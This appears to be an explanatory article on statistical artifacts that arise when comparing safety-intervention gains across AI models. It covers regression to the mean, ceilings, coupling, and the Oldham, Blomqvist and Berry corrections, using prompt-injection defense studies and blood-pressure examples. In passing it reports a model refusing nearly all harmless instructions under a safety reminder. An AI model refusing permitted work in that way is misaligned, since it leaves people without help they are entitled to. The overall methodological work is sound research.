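# Separating Real Effects from Baseline Artifacts When Comparing Safety Interventions Across AI Models

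## The question and the three sources of false patterns

A safety intervention is any change meant to make an AI model less likely to do harm, such as a sentence added to the model's instructions, a filter around the model or a further round of training. To test one, researchers give a language model a set of test cases, score how safely it behaves, and repeat the test with the intervention in place. The first score is the baseline and the second is the follow-up. The gain is the follow-up minus the baseline, signed so that a positive gain means safer behavior. When researchers run the same test on several models, the least safe ones often show the largest gains. This pattern may be real, but it may also come partly or entirely from noisy measurement, a scale that stops at 0% and 100%, or the subtraction used to calculate the gain.

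### A claim from 2025

A typical example comes from a study of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or a stored document. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) ran 847 such attacks on seven models of the 2023 generation, first undefended and then with three layers of defense: a filter on the retrieved text, stricter instructions, and a check on the model's answer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 73.2% to 8.7%. The paper reports that the more vulnerable models improved more in absolute terms, while the relative reduction was similar across models.

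The averages are mostly consistent. A fall of 64.5 points is 88.1% of the starting rate, as the results section states, but the introduction gives 89.4%, which doesn't match the results table. The paper gives less data for individual models. Undefended rates ranged from 61.4% for Claude 2.1 to 82.3% for Mistral 7B, but the defended rates appear only in a chart, without printed values, and the paper reports no correlation.

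If every model's rate fell by exactly 88.1%, though, Claude 2.1's would drop 54 percentage points and Mistral 7B's would drop 73. So the two halves of the claim are one fact, because with equal proportional reductions, a model with a higher starting rate must drop by more points. The printed breakdown by attack type shows the same pattern. Success fell by 77 points for the type that started highest and by 54 for the type that started lowest, while all five relative reductions lie between 85% and 91%. With the defense in place, the five types end up within 3.5 points of each other, so the size of each drop depends almost entirely on the starting rate (the correlation is 0.99).

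Newer papers make similar claims. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents, programs that use tools on a person's behalf. Added safety instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by only +0.4, +0.3 and -0.3. The paper concludes that weaker models respond more to instructions. No configuration averaged above 74.8 out of 100, so the strong models still had room to improve. But chance alone can easily move a score near 70% on 580 scenarios by two points, and DeepSeek is the only weak model whose gain the paper cites. In *SEDATE* (2026), which describes a method of intervening on selected neurons, models without safety training improved most, in several cases by more than 50 points.

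*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) argues the reverse, that weakly aligned models gain little from a safety reminder because they have too little safety training for it to draw on.

### Harm rates, refusal rates and judges

A harm rate is the share of test cases in which the model did the harmful thing. When the test cases are attacks, most papers call it the attack success rate. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether the requests were harmful or harmless, because a model can bring its harm rate to zero by refusing everything. In the robot study, medgemma-4b-it came close to doing so when given the reminder. It refused nearly all harmless instructions, which made it useless as a health attendant.

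A judge, which can be a person but is far more often another program, decides which responses count as harmful. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, by Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), four language models judged the same episodes, and most pairs of judges agreed more than 85% of the time. The judge that Naik and colleagues used matched human labels in 56 of 60 cases. Agreement can be far worse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), attacks written in less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, in 94 according to a fine-tuned scoring model, and in 4 according to a third scorer. Many of the disputed replies only translated the request back into English. An intervention that changes how a model words its answers could therefore change the model's measured harm rate without changing how harmful the answers are.

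Whether an intervention works better on less safe models matters both for deciding where to deploy it and for predicting whether it will help future models. In *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), the same safety prompt lowered attack success in seven of nine proprietary models and raised it in all four open ones, so an operator who added it everywhere would have made some systems worse. An intervention that helps only unsafe models may also have little to offer the safer models that replace them, while one that showed no benefit on today's safest models only because their scores had no room to improve may still have much to offer. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, complains that people often rely on isolated findings to argue about whether alignment gets easier or harder as models grow. For safety interventions during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, *Alignment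 Pretraining* (2026) lists the effect of scale as unknown; its models were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in production.

### Three ways to get the pattern from nothing

Five invented models are each tested on 50 harmful requests. The score is the safe rate, which is 100% minus the harm rate. An added instruction raises every model's true safe rate by 10 points, up to a maximum of 100%. The last two columns replace each model's real follow-up score with another model's.

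| Model | True rate before | True rate after | Baseline | Follow-up | Gain | Shuffled follow-up | Shuffled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 32 | 52 | +20 | 72 | +40 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 54 | 58 | +4 | 100 | +46 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 56 | 72 | +16 | 52 | -4 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 76 | 78 | +2 | 58 | -18 |
| E | 96 | 100 | 96 | 100 | +4 | 78 | -18 |

The instruction had exactly the same effect on models A, B, C and D, but the correlation between measured baseline and gain is -0.76. Anyone who saw only the measured scores would conclude that the instruction works best on the least safe models.

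Noise in the baseline causes most of the distortion among those four models. Model A had an unlucky first test and scored 32 instead of 40, which is an ordinary error with 50 requests. That bad luck did not carry over to the second test, so 8 points of A's 20-point gain are recovery from it. Model D had a lucky first test, which hid nearly all of its gain. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme noisy scores to be less extreme the second time. Real tests can be noisier than this invented one. In *ACEA* (2026), three runs of the same attacker and defender against the same target gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

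The ceiling limited Model E. Its headroom, the distance between its baseline and the best possible score, was only 4 points, so it could not show a gain of 10. (On a harm rate, the same limit is a floor at 0%.) Jia and colleagues tested twelve models with and without a safety warning, and attributed the small change in the Claude models to a floor effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes "very little headroom" in models that already refused almost everything. With the standard training method, harmful responses were already at or near zero in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, which left the new method little or nothing to improve. Headroom also depends on the choice of test cases. In *INFUSE* (2026), explicit instructions against prompt injection cut mean attack success by 43.9 points, from 58.2% to 14.3%, on a subset of the benchmark. On the full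 benchmark, the undefended average was only 19.6%, so a fall that large was impossible.

The shuffled columns isolate the effect of the shared baseline term. The shuffled follow-ups are almost uncorrelated with the baselines (-0.05), yet the shuffled gains correlate with the baselines at -0.80. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) call this mathematical coupling, which occurs when one variable is part of another. The gain is the follow-up minus the baseline, so a low baseline raises the gain.

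Coupling and noise are easy to confuse because subtracting the baseline to calculate the gain carries any baseline error into the gain. In *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, Fontanari and Santos (2025) attribute coupling to how change is calculated and regression to the mean to how the data are measured. Plotting follow-up against baseline, without subtracting, removes the coupling, but noise still flattens the line.

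### Where -0.71 comes from

The shuffled columns roughly illustrate a standard result. Let the baseline B and the follow-up F be unrelated scores with the same variance, V, and let the gain be G = F - B.

The covariance of B and G is the covariance of B and F, which is zero, minus the variance of B. That leaves -V. The variance of G is the sum of the two variances, 2V. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

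corr(B, G) = -V / (√V × √(2V)) = -1/√2 ≈ -0.71.

Squared, that is one half: the baseline "explains" half the variation in gains between scores that have nothing to do with each other.

If B and F do correlate, at some value r, and still have equal variances, the same steps give

corr(B, G) = -√((1 - r)/2).

The variances need not be equal either. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke patients, give the general formula, in which k is the variance of the follow-up divided by that of the baseline:

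corr(B, G) = (r√k - 1) / √(1 + k - 2r√k).

As follow-up scores bunch together, k shrinks toward zero and the correlation approaches -1, whatever r is. In the prompt-injection study, k is about 0.02 across the five attack types. Goldsmith and colleagues rightly add that a drop in variance is itself evidence that something happened. The defense did bring all five types down to a similar low rate, but the correlation of 0.99 provides no further evidence of an effect.

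A relative reduction still depends on the baseline, because the baseline is its denominator. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, shows that two unrelated scores with equal means and variances again give a correlation of about 0.71 in size, here between percentage change and baseline. In one of Tu's examples, 47 gum lesions treated by surgery, deeper pockets seemed to shrink by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.354 that was significant when tested against zero. The right comparison value was 0.63, and tested against that, the data suggested that deeper pockets shrank by a smaller percentage. A claim of similar relative reductions therefore also needs to be tested against the right comparison value.

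### Baseline dependence and two null hypotheses

The thing worth estimating is baseline dependence, a true relation between where a model starts and how much the intervention changes it. Fontanari and Santos write it as a slope, β:

true gain = α + β × true baseline + variation particular to each model.

If β is zero, the starting point makes no systematic difference. If β is -0.3, a model whose true baseline is 10 points lower has a true gain 3 points larger, on average. A uniform 88.1% cut in harm rates corresponds to a β of -0.88 in percentage points. So if the 2025 claim is right about the relative cut, it describes real baseline dependence on that scale, but any defense that prevents nearly all harm would produce the same kind of dependence.

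Whether an observed correlation is surprising depends on what it would be if nothing interesting were going on, and "nothing interesting" can mean two things.

Under the equal-shift hypothesis, every model moves by the same amount. With perfect measurement, all gains would be identical and so could not correlate with baseline. With noise, and assuming both tests are equally noisy, baseline and follow-up correlate at the reliability R, the share of the variance in measured baselines that reflects true differences between models. When R is 0.9, substituting it for r in the formula gives a correlation of -0.22 between baseline and gain. The other hypothesis, that follow-up is unrelated to baseline, gives -0.71.

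The two predictions differ because they assume different amounts of the baseline carry over to follow-up. If every model shifts by the same amount, each model's true starting position carries over in full and cancels in the subtraction, so only the noise is left to correlate. If follow-up is unrelated to baseline, none of the starting position carries over, so the subtraction doesn't cancel any of it.

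For an added instruction, the equal shift is usually the better null. The underlying model is the same before and after, so its earlier behavior should help predict its later behavior. Fontanari and Santos point out that researchers often test the other hypothesis, that the two are unrelated, when they want to know whether a treatment affects everyone equally. The choice matters because an observed correlation of -0.5 is unremarkable if the null predicts -0.71, but much stronger than an equal shift predicts at a reliability of 0.9.

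Other fields already compare against such values. *Individualised prediction of longitudinal change in multimodal brain imaging* reported a correlation of -0.63 between baseline and change for one brain network. Noise alone would have given about -0.49, so the paper treated only the difference as a sign of real change. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of how people move under mental load, built the null from its own data by pooling each person's measurements from both conditions, splitting them again at random, and recomputing the correlation.

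### Log-odds

Whether two changes are "the same amount" also depends on the scale. The log-odds of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), and unlike a percentage it has no upper or lower bound. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 90% has 2.2, and a rate of 99% has 4.6. On this scale, the 9-point increase from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the 40-point increase from 50% to 90%.

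*Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often models used their tools safely under three versions of the instructions. The rate ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. The paper takes this as a sign that Claude's safety comes largely from training, while much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. GPT-5.2's range was 2.7 times as wide as Claude's in percentage points (57 against 21). In log-odds, GPT-5.2 went from -1.66 to 0.99 and Claude from 1.05 to 2.94, which makes GPT-5.2's range only 1.4 times as wide. GPT-5.2 still varied more, but the ratio falls by about half after accounting for Claude's position near the top of the percentage scale.

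An intervention that adds exactly 1 to every model's log-odds would raise a model at 50% by 23 percentage points and a model at 95% by 3. This effect depends strongly on the baseline when measured in percentage points, but not at all when measured in log-odds. Converting to log-odds doesn't help with scores of 0% or 100%, which have no finite log-odds. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), 11 of 22 models refused every request on one benchmark, and no formula can distinguish between them because their scores are identical.

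## Blood pressure measured twice: what noise does to gains

Blood pressure varies from hour to hour, and a cuff measures it imperfectly, so two readings from the same untreated person rarely match. That makes it hard to tell whether a drug does more for people with very high pressure than for people with slightly raised pressure. According to Chiolero and colleagues, many drug trials reported that it does, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used more suitable analyses.

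Fontanari and Santos use blood pressure to show how such a pattern arises. Their model takes the equation for true change, with β as the baseline dependence, and adds random error to both measurements:

measured baseline = true baseline + error

measured follow-up = true follow-up + new error

The errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. People's true responses can also differ in ways their baselines do not predict (individual variation).

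### The slope that noise produces

Researchers usually fit a straight line to measured change against measured baseline. The slope of that line, before any correction, is the crude slope. It equals the covariance of change and baseline divided by the variance of the baseline. True differences between people contribute β times their variance to the covariance. The baseline error contributes as well, because it enters the baseline with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign, so its variance comes off the total. Dividing by the variance of the measured baselines gives

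expected crude slope = βR - (1 - R),

where R is the reliability. When β is zero, the expected slope is R - 1, which is negative whenever there is any error at all.

In the blood-pressure figures, true pressures have a mean of 141 mmHg and a standard deviation of 13.6, and the error has a standard deviation of 9.1. The variances are 185 and 83, so R is 185/268, or about 0.69, and noise alone should produce a slope of about -0.31.

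Suppose a drug lowers everyone's true pressure by exactly 20. People who read 161 at baseline, 20 above the mean, have an average true pressure of only 154.8, because some of them read high by chance. Their readings will fall by 26.2 on average, while the readings of people who started at 121 will fall by only 13.8. The drug seems to work almost twice as well on the first group, even though its true effect is the same in both.

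With these figures, the same formula gives a crude slope of zero only when the true β is +0.45, so a crude slope of zero is not evidence that the baseline makes no difference.

Variation in how individuals respond affects the correlation between baseline and change but not the expected slope, because the slope formula does not include it. In the blood-pressure example, the correlation is -0.39 if everyone responds identically and -0.31 if responses vary with a standard deviation of 10. The slope is therefore easier to compare with a null value than the correlation is. The formula also leaves out follow-up error, which will matter for harm rates, where the two tests are seldom equally noisy.

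Regression to the mean also works backward in time. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a darts beginner who scores 27 out of 30, and who will probably do worse in the next round but probably also did worse in an earlier one. The paper uses this as a check, swapping the two measurements to see whether the effect changes sign, as a real one should. For the drug that lowers everyone's pressure by 20, the slope is still negative after the swap, at -0.31. With perfect measurement, a drug that halved the differences between people would give a slope of -0.5 forward and +1 backward. But with measurement errors as large as those in blood pressure readings, its backward slope is -0.28, so when the data are this noisy, the check can make a real effect look like an artifact.

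### Oldham's method

In 1962 the medical statistician P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two readings instead of with the first. A baseline error pushes the change and the average in opposite directions, a follow-up error pushes them in the same direction, and if both readings are equally noisy the two effects cancel. Writing B for baseline and F for follow-up,

cov(F - B, (F + B)/2) = (var F - var B)/2.

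The covariance is zero exactly when the two variances are equal, so Oldham's method tests whether people (or models) became more or less alike between the two measurements. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the spread stays the same and the expected result is zero, whatever the reliability R. This makes the method attractive, because R is unknown in most studies.

But spread can change for other reasons. If people respond differently to a drug in ways unrelated to their baseline, the follow-up readings become more spread out. In the blood-pressure example, individual variation with a standard deviation of 10 raises the variance from 268 to 368, and Oldham's correlation is +0.19 even though β is zero. A real β of -0.32 would offset this increase in spread, and Oldham's correlation would then be about zero. Chiolero and colleagues add that the method estimates how change relates to the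 value midway between the two measurements, which isn't what most researchers want to know.

A ceiling distorts the result the other way. If four models have true safe rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and an instruction adds exactly 1 to each model's log-odds, the new rates are 80%, 86%, 92% and 96%. The variance falls by more than 70%, and Oldham's correlation is close to -1 even without noise, purely because of the percentage scale. Noise also shrinks near the ends of the scale. A rate based on 100 answers has a standard error of 5 points at 50% and about 2 points at 5%, so an intervention that lowers harm rates reduces the follow-up variance a little further even if the models' true rates are no closer together.

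### Blomqvist's correction and Berry's

If R is known, the slope formula can be solved for β. The statistician Nils Blomqvist published this correction in 1977, and Svärdsudd and Blomqvist (1978), in *A New Method for Investigating the Relation between Change and Initial Value*, applied it to blood pressure. With k for the error's share of the measured variance, which is 1 - R,

corrected slope = (crude slope + k) / (1 - k).

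With k at 0.31, the correction changes a crude slope of -0.42 to -0.16. Chiolero and colleagues tested it on simulated cohorts of 500 children whose body mass index rose faster the higher it started. On average, the correction recovered the true relation whether measurement error made up a twentieth of the variance or half of it. Oldham's method failed to do so in most scenarios. But the correction needs an accurate k. The corrected slopes were too low when the simulation understated the error and too high when it overstated it.

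Fontanari and Santos object that the corrected slope is too imprecise. In samples of 100 simulated patients, its variance was about 0.020, roughly twice that of the crude slope, so a true β of zero would often be estimated as -0.2 or +0.2. The corrected slope became unstable below about 50 patients, and comparisons of AI models rarely include that many models. This instability occurs because the measured variance in a small sample can be close to the error variance, which makes the denominator nearly zero.

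Most of the doubling in variance does little damage, because dividing by R scales the estimate and its error by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. With R at 0.69, that scaling alone multiplies the variance by 2.1. The instability is a problem, but it depends on reliability as well as sample size. At an R of 0.96, the denominator stays well away from zero and the correction changes very little.

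Donald Berry and colleagues proposed the Berry correction in 1984, and ecologists adopted it widely. It needs no outside estimate of error because it replaces the error's share with the correlation between the two readings, r. This amounts to adding 1 - r to the crude slope. Fontanari and Santos show that the correction works only when baseline and follow-up have equal variances. Individual variation lowers r, so the correction removes that variation as if it were measurement error. In the blood-pressure example the corrected slope should be zero, but their definitions give about +0.10. (The printed value is 0.08, and a later equation gives the bias the wrong sign.) With perfect measurement and the same individual variation, the correction would turn a correct slope of zero into +0.19. When noise dominates the data, the corrected slope approaches zero however strong the real dependence is.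 This makes the method look good when the true value is zero, and in their simulations of that case it beat both alternatives in samples of under 200.

The choice of method can determine the conclusion. In a study of 111 blue tits, biologists tested whether long telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten faster than short ones. The crude slope of change on starting length was -0.77, which suggests they do. Berry's correction gave +0.01, and Blomqvist's gave -0.52.

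### Testing the crude slope against R - 1

Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and testing whether it differs from R - 1, instead of from zero as is usual.

They demonstrate it on 100 simulated patients whose true β was zero. The crude slope was -0.42, and resampling the patients 10,000 times with replacement gave a 95% interval of -0.57 to -0.29. The interval excludes zero, so the usual test would have indicated a false dependence. It includes the null slope, R - 1 = -0.31, so the test against that value correctly does not reject the equal shift. For the blue tits, with a published estimate of 0.479 for R, the null slope is -0.521 and the interval runs from -1.037 to -0.517. The null slope is only just inside the interval, which is weak support for either side.

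If R were known exactly, this test would be the same as testing whether Blomqvist's corrected slope is zero, because the corrected slope is zero exactly when the crude slope is R - 1. The two gave different intervals for the blue tits because the correction held the error variance fixed while the measured variance changed from one resample to the next. The crude slope is useful mainly because it is stable and a reader can try several values of R. In data on the heat tolerance of 30 lizards, the crude slope was -0.87, with an interval of -1.26 to -0.42. An equal shift is compatible with those data only if R is 0.585 or lower, so it is not compatible if the lizard measurements are as reliable as blood pressure measurements.

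Even with a large sample, estimating R requires measuring the same people twice under the same conditions. When Fontanari and Santos treated R as unknown in their simulated patients, every β from about -0.42 to -0.08 fitted the data equally well, because a weak dependence with little noise produces the same variances and covariance as a still weaker one with more noise. More patients would make the estimates of those variances more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

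### The same arithmetic for harm rates

Language models are easier to study than patients in this respect, because a researcher can repeat a test at will and calculate much of the error in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a measured harm rate as √(p(1 - p)/n), where p is the model's true harm rate and n is the number of independent prompts, each answered once. With 100 answers and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

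Reliability then depends on how different the models are. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true variance and the error variance are both 25, R is 0.5, and an intervention that helps every model equally will produce a slope of -0.5. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, R is 0.96 and the slope is -0.04. Noise therefore matters most when the models are similar, such as the latest releases from a few leading companies.

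| Spread of true rates (standard deviation) | 50 answers | 100 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | -0.67 | -0.50 | -0.17 |
| 10 points | -0.33 | -0.20 | -0.05 |
| 25 points | -0.07 | -0.04 | -0.01 |

The table gives the slope to expect from noise alone, R - 1, for models whose harm rates are near 50%.

This is enough to check the 2025 claim about prompt injection. Attack success rates for the seven undefended models spanned 20.9 points, which for seven values means a standard deviation of at least 6.0 points. If each model faced all 847 attacks, the standard error of each rate was about 1.5 points. R was then at least 0.94, and noise could account for a slope of only about -0.06. Measurement error therefore explains very little of why the more vulnerable models had larger drops.

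The crude slope is also imprecise when there are few models. With ten models, 100 answers each and true rates spread by 5 points, it has a standard error of about 0.29 around its expected value of -0.5, so almost any slope between -1 and 0 is compatible with an equal shift. If the spread is 25 points instead, the standard error is about 0.09, and a slope of -0.3 would be evidence against an equal shift.

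The binomial formula can also understate the error. Many safety tests include the same request in several wordings, and the answers to those are not independent. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Solomon Messing's 2026 paper, *Hidden measurement error in LLM pipelines*, found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. If that held for the 5-point error above, the true error would be between 8 and 12.5 points, and R among models spread by 25 points would drop from 0.96 to between 0.80 and 0.90. It is safer to estimate the noise directly by testing each model twice with no intervention, a null test that *A Calibrated Instrument* also uses. The slope of the change between the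 two runs against the first run's score estimates R - 1.

The second baseline run also allows a method described by Chiolero and colleagues, which uses one baseline reading to calculate the change and the other as the baseline on the horizontal axis. The change and the plotted baseline then no longer share an error, so the expected slope is βR. This slope is too shallow when β isn't zero, but it is zero when β is zero, so we can test whether β is zero without knowing R. The extra reading requires another appointment for a patient but only a rerun of the prompts for a model.

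### Random answers and the choice of prompts

A measured harm rate can miss the true rate for two reasons. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The prompts are also a sample, and may include an unusually large share of requests that a particular model handles badly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of error prediction noise and the second data noise. When each prompt gets one answer, their variances add up to the binomial variance.

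Luck in decoding is new on every run, so it produces regression to the mean. Luck with the prompts stays the same if both conditions use the same prompts, so much of it cancels when the baseline is subtracted, and in the slope formula it behaves like a true difference between models. In an example from Miller, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and decoding supplies two thirds of the variance while the choice of prompts supplies one third. With that split, decoding would account for about 17 of the 25 squared points of error in the earlier example. If true rates were spread by 5 points, the null slope would then be -0.33 instead of -0.5, provided each model's luck with the prompts was independent of the others' and carried over in full from the baseline to the intervention run. In practice it carries over only partly, because an intervention may fix some kinds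 of request but not others.

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and found that, when two models answer the same questions, decoding usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Those benchmarks tested correctness, and safety tests may differ. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures, which set how random the decoding is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got answers with more than one label, where the labels were refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

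For Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 1.5% of answers differed from the most common label for their request at temperature 0, and 7.4% did at temperature 1. The model refused about 79% of the time overall. Given these rates, decoding can account for at most about 9% of the binomial variance at temperature 0 and 45% at temperature 1, and the rest comes from the choice of requests. So for plain harmful requests like these, the binomial formula overstates the noise in gains measured on the same prompts. Some flips also came from the judge rather than the model. Larsen traced at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

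Researchers can reduce decoding noise by collecting several answers per prompt. In Miller's example, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the behavior under study. Lowering it can also turn decoding noise into prompt noise. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time at normal temperature may refuse it every time at temperature 0, so the measured rate depends more on which requests are in the set.

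### Prompts chosen because the model failed

Regression to the mean affects single prompts as well as whole models, and the effect on prompts can be much larger. Suppose a model always fails 100 of 1,000 prompts, fails another 200 half the time, and never fails the other 700. On the first run it fails about 200 prompts, the 100 it always fails and about half of the uncertain ones. A researcher collects those 200 and runs them again without changing anything. The 100 that always fail do so again, but only about 50 of the others do, so the failure rate among the collected prompts drops from 100% to about 75%. If the researcher reran all 1,000 prompts, the failure rate would still be about 20%, because about 50 uncertain prompts that passed the first time would now fail.

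Prompts that failed the first time will fail on the rerun at a rate equal to the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is each prompt's chance of failure and both averages cover the full original set of prompts. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the prompts that failed will pass on the rerun without any intervention.

Selecting on failure is natural, since prompts that a model already handles safely have nothing to fix. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how defenses against prompt injection achieve their results, testing defended models on the examples in which the undefended model had obeyed the injected instruction. With Llama 3.1 8B, a defense called SecAlign made the model handle the text correctly in 54.0% of these examples and ignore the injected text in 36.6%. For another defense,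 DefensiveTokens, the figures were 26.8% and 60.3%. Some of the examples might have come out well on a second undefended run, so part of each improvement may be due to selection. The comparison between the defenses is safer, because both were tested on the same selected examples. The overall effect cannot be an artifact of selection, since SecAlign reduced the share of injected instructions that the model obeyed from 49.1% to 0.7% across all 1,168 examples.

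A simple precaution is to use one run to choose the failing prompts and a fresh run to measure their baseline, so that the bad luck that got some prompts chosen doesn't bias the baseline.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to measure how often researchers would misjudge change on individual questions from a single run. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the "intervention" was a new version of the model. The test measured knowledge, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. The index is the change in a score divided by the standard error of that change, and a value beyond 1.96 counts as reliable.

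Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but accuracy on many individual questions changed a lot in both directions. Among the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this asymmetry to regression toward the middle and to the limits of the scale, but argues that regression cannot explain why Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law.

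For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the ten-answer results with a single run in which the model always chose its most probable next word. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25%) had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of those.

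Both percentages depend on a generous definition of reliable change. Cacioli used one average standard error for every question in a pair, and most questions had little error because a model nearly always got them right or nearly always got them wrong. The resulting threshold for Llama was 0.167, so a shift of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. For a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone produces a shift at least that large in about half of all comparisons. A check that estimated error separately by difficulty flagged even more questions, but it doesn't change how often chance produces such a shift. Some of the 179 missed changes were therefore probably noise in the ten-answer scores, and the single run correctly showed no change for those questions.

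## Language-model studies that tested their own gains for the artifact

Three 2026 studies of language models checked whether noise or arithmetic could explain the relation between their baselines and gains. They cover forecasting, step-by-step reasoning and the prediction of failures in AI agents, and none tests a safety intervention. But each measures gain as a follow-up score minus a baseline, across models or datasets that started at different levels, so the same checks work for harm rates.

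### Seven models and 40 forecasting questions

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, studied how much language models improve their forecasts when they get more evidence. The main test used 40 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. All 40 resolved after the models' training data ended. Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic forecast each question three times at each of four levels of context: none, neutral background, a short summary of the evidence, and a full briefing. The score for a level is the average probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a model that always answers 50% scores 0.5.

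The measure of improvement, the update slope, is the slope of a straight line through the four scores. If a0 to a3 are the scores from no context to full briefing, the usual least-squares formula reduces to

update slope = 0.3(a3 - a0) + 0.1(a2 - a1).

No score can exceed 1, so a model's headroom is 1 - a0. If more evidence never lowers the score, the slope is steepest when the model stays at a0 for the first two levels and then jumps to 1. Both differences then equal the headroom, and the slope is 0.4 times the headroom. A model that starts at 0.5 can reach a slope of 0.2, but one that starts at 0.9 cannot exceed 0.04, however well it uses the evidence.

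Dividing the slope by this ceiling gives the share of headroom used. The ceiling does not force models to use equal shares. If it did, slopes would be proportional to headroom, and the models that started worst would improve most. The models stayed far below the ceiling, using 27% to 41% of their headroom when the language model that wrote the evidence knew how each question had resolved, and 2% to 13% when it did not. Hindsight in the writing may explain that gap, or the uninformed writer may have produced weaker evidence. A search for explicit leaks found them in only 1.67% of cases. A safety instruction's measured gains could be similarly inflated if its writer had already read the test prompts.

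Jenkins and Cardei then applied the methods from the blood-pressure literature. They used the three repeated forecasts at each level to estimate measurement error, which made up 4.1% of the variance in baselines. Their results match the version with the informed writer. The table compares them with the values expected under two null hypotheses, given that share of error and an equal spread of scores before and after.

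| Check | Result | If every model gained equally | If start and finish were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of total change with baseline | -0.55 | -0.14 | -0.71 |
| Oldham's correlation | -0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of change on baseline | -0.582 | -0.041 | -1 |
| Slope after Blomqvist's correction | -0.564 | 0 | -1 |

Noise in the forecasts did not produce the pattern, because removing it barely changes the slope. Jenkins and Cardei say this too, but they go too far in reading the change from -0.55 to -0.02 as a sign of mathematical coupling "rather than a substantive association." Oldham's method compares the spread of scores before and after, and here the spread hardly changed. Both null hypotheses predict that result, as the table shows, so it cannot distinguish between them.

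The four numbers are consistent with each other. A model that started 10 points ahead of another finished about 4 points ahead on average. The models also responded to the evidence in ways their baselines did not predict, which restored about as much spread as the shrinking leads had removed. The correlation between first and last scores is about 0.43. Whether to call this an artifact depends on the null hypothesis. In forecasting, a full briefing is meant to replace the model's first guess, so unrelated scores are a reasonable comparison, and -0.55 is unremarkable. For an added safety instruction, an equal shift across models is the better comparison, so the same four numbers would suggest real baseline dependence.

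With seven models, these figures would be only weak evidence for it, and Jenkins and Cardei call them all descriptive. An ordinary 95% interval for a correlation of -0.55 among seven models runs from -0.92 to +0.35. The result also depends on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which started highest, at 0.577, and had the shallowest slope. The printed update slopes correlate with the baselines at -0.51 across all seven models, but at +0.04 without Haiku. For six of the questions, Haiku also gave no usable forecast at one or more levels, mostly where it had little or no context, so its baseline covers only the questions it answered.

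The 4.1% is probably also too low, because repeating forecasts on the same questions cannot measure luck with the questions. A model that leans toward "no" when it has no information will look good if most of the 40 events did not occur, and it can lose that advantage once it receives the briefing. Luck with the questions could matter a good deal, because the seven models' baselines were within 8 points of each other, and the study attributes 85% of the variance in final forecast error to the questions and only 0.5% to the models. But this luck would have to be very large to explain the whole result. If every model's error had shifted by the same amount, measurement error would have to make up 58% of the variance in baselines to produce the observed slope.

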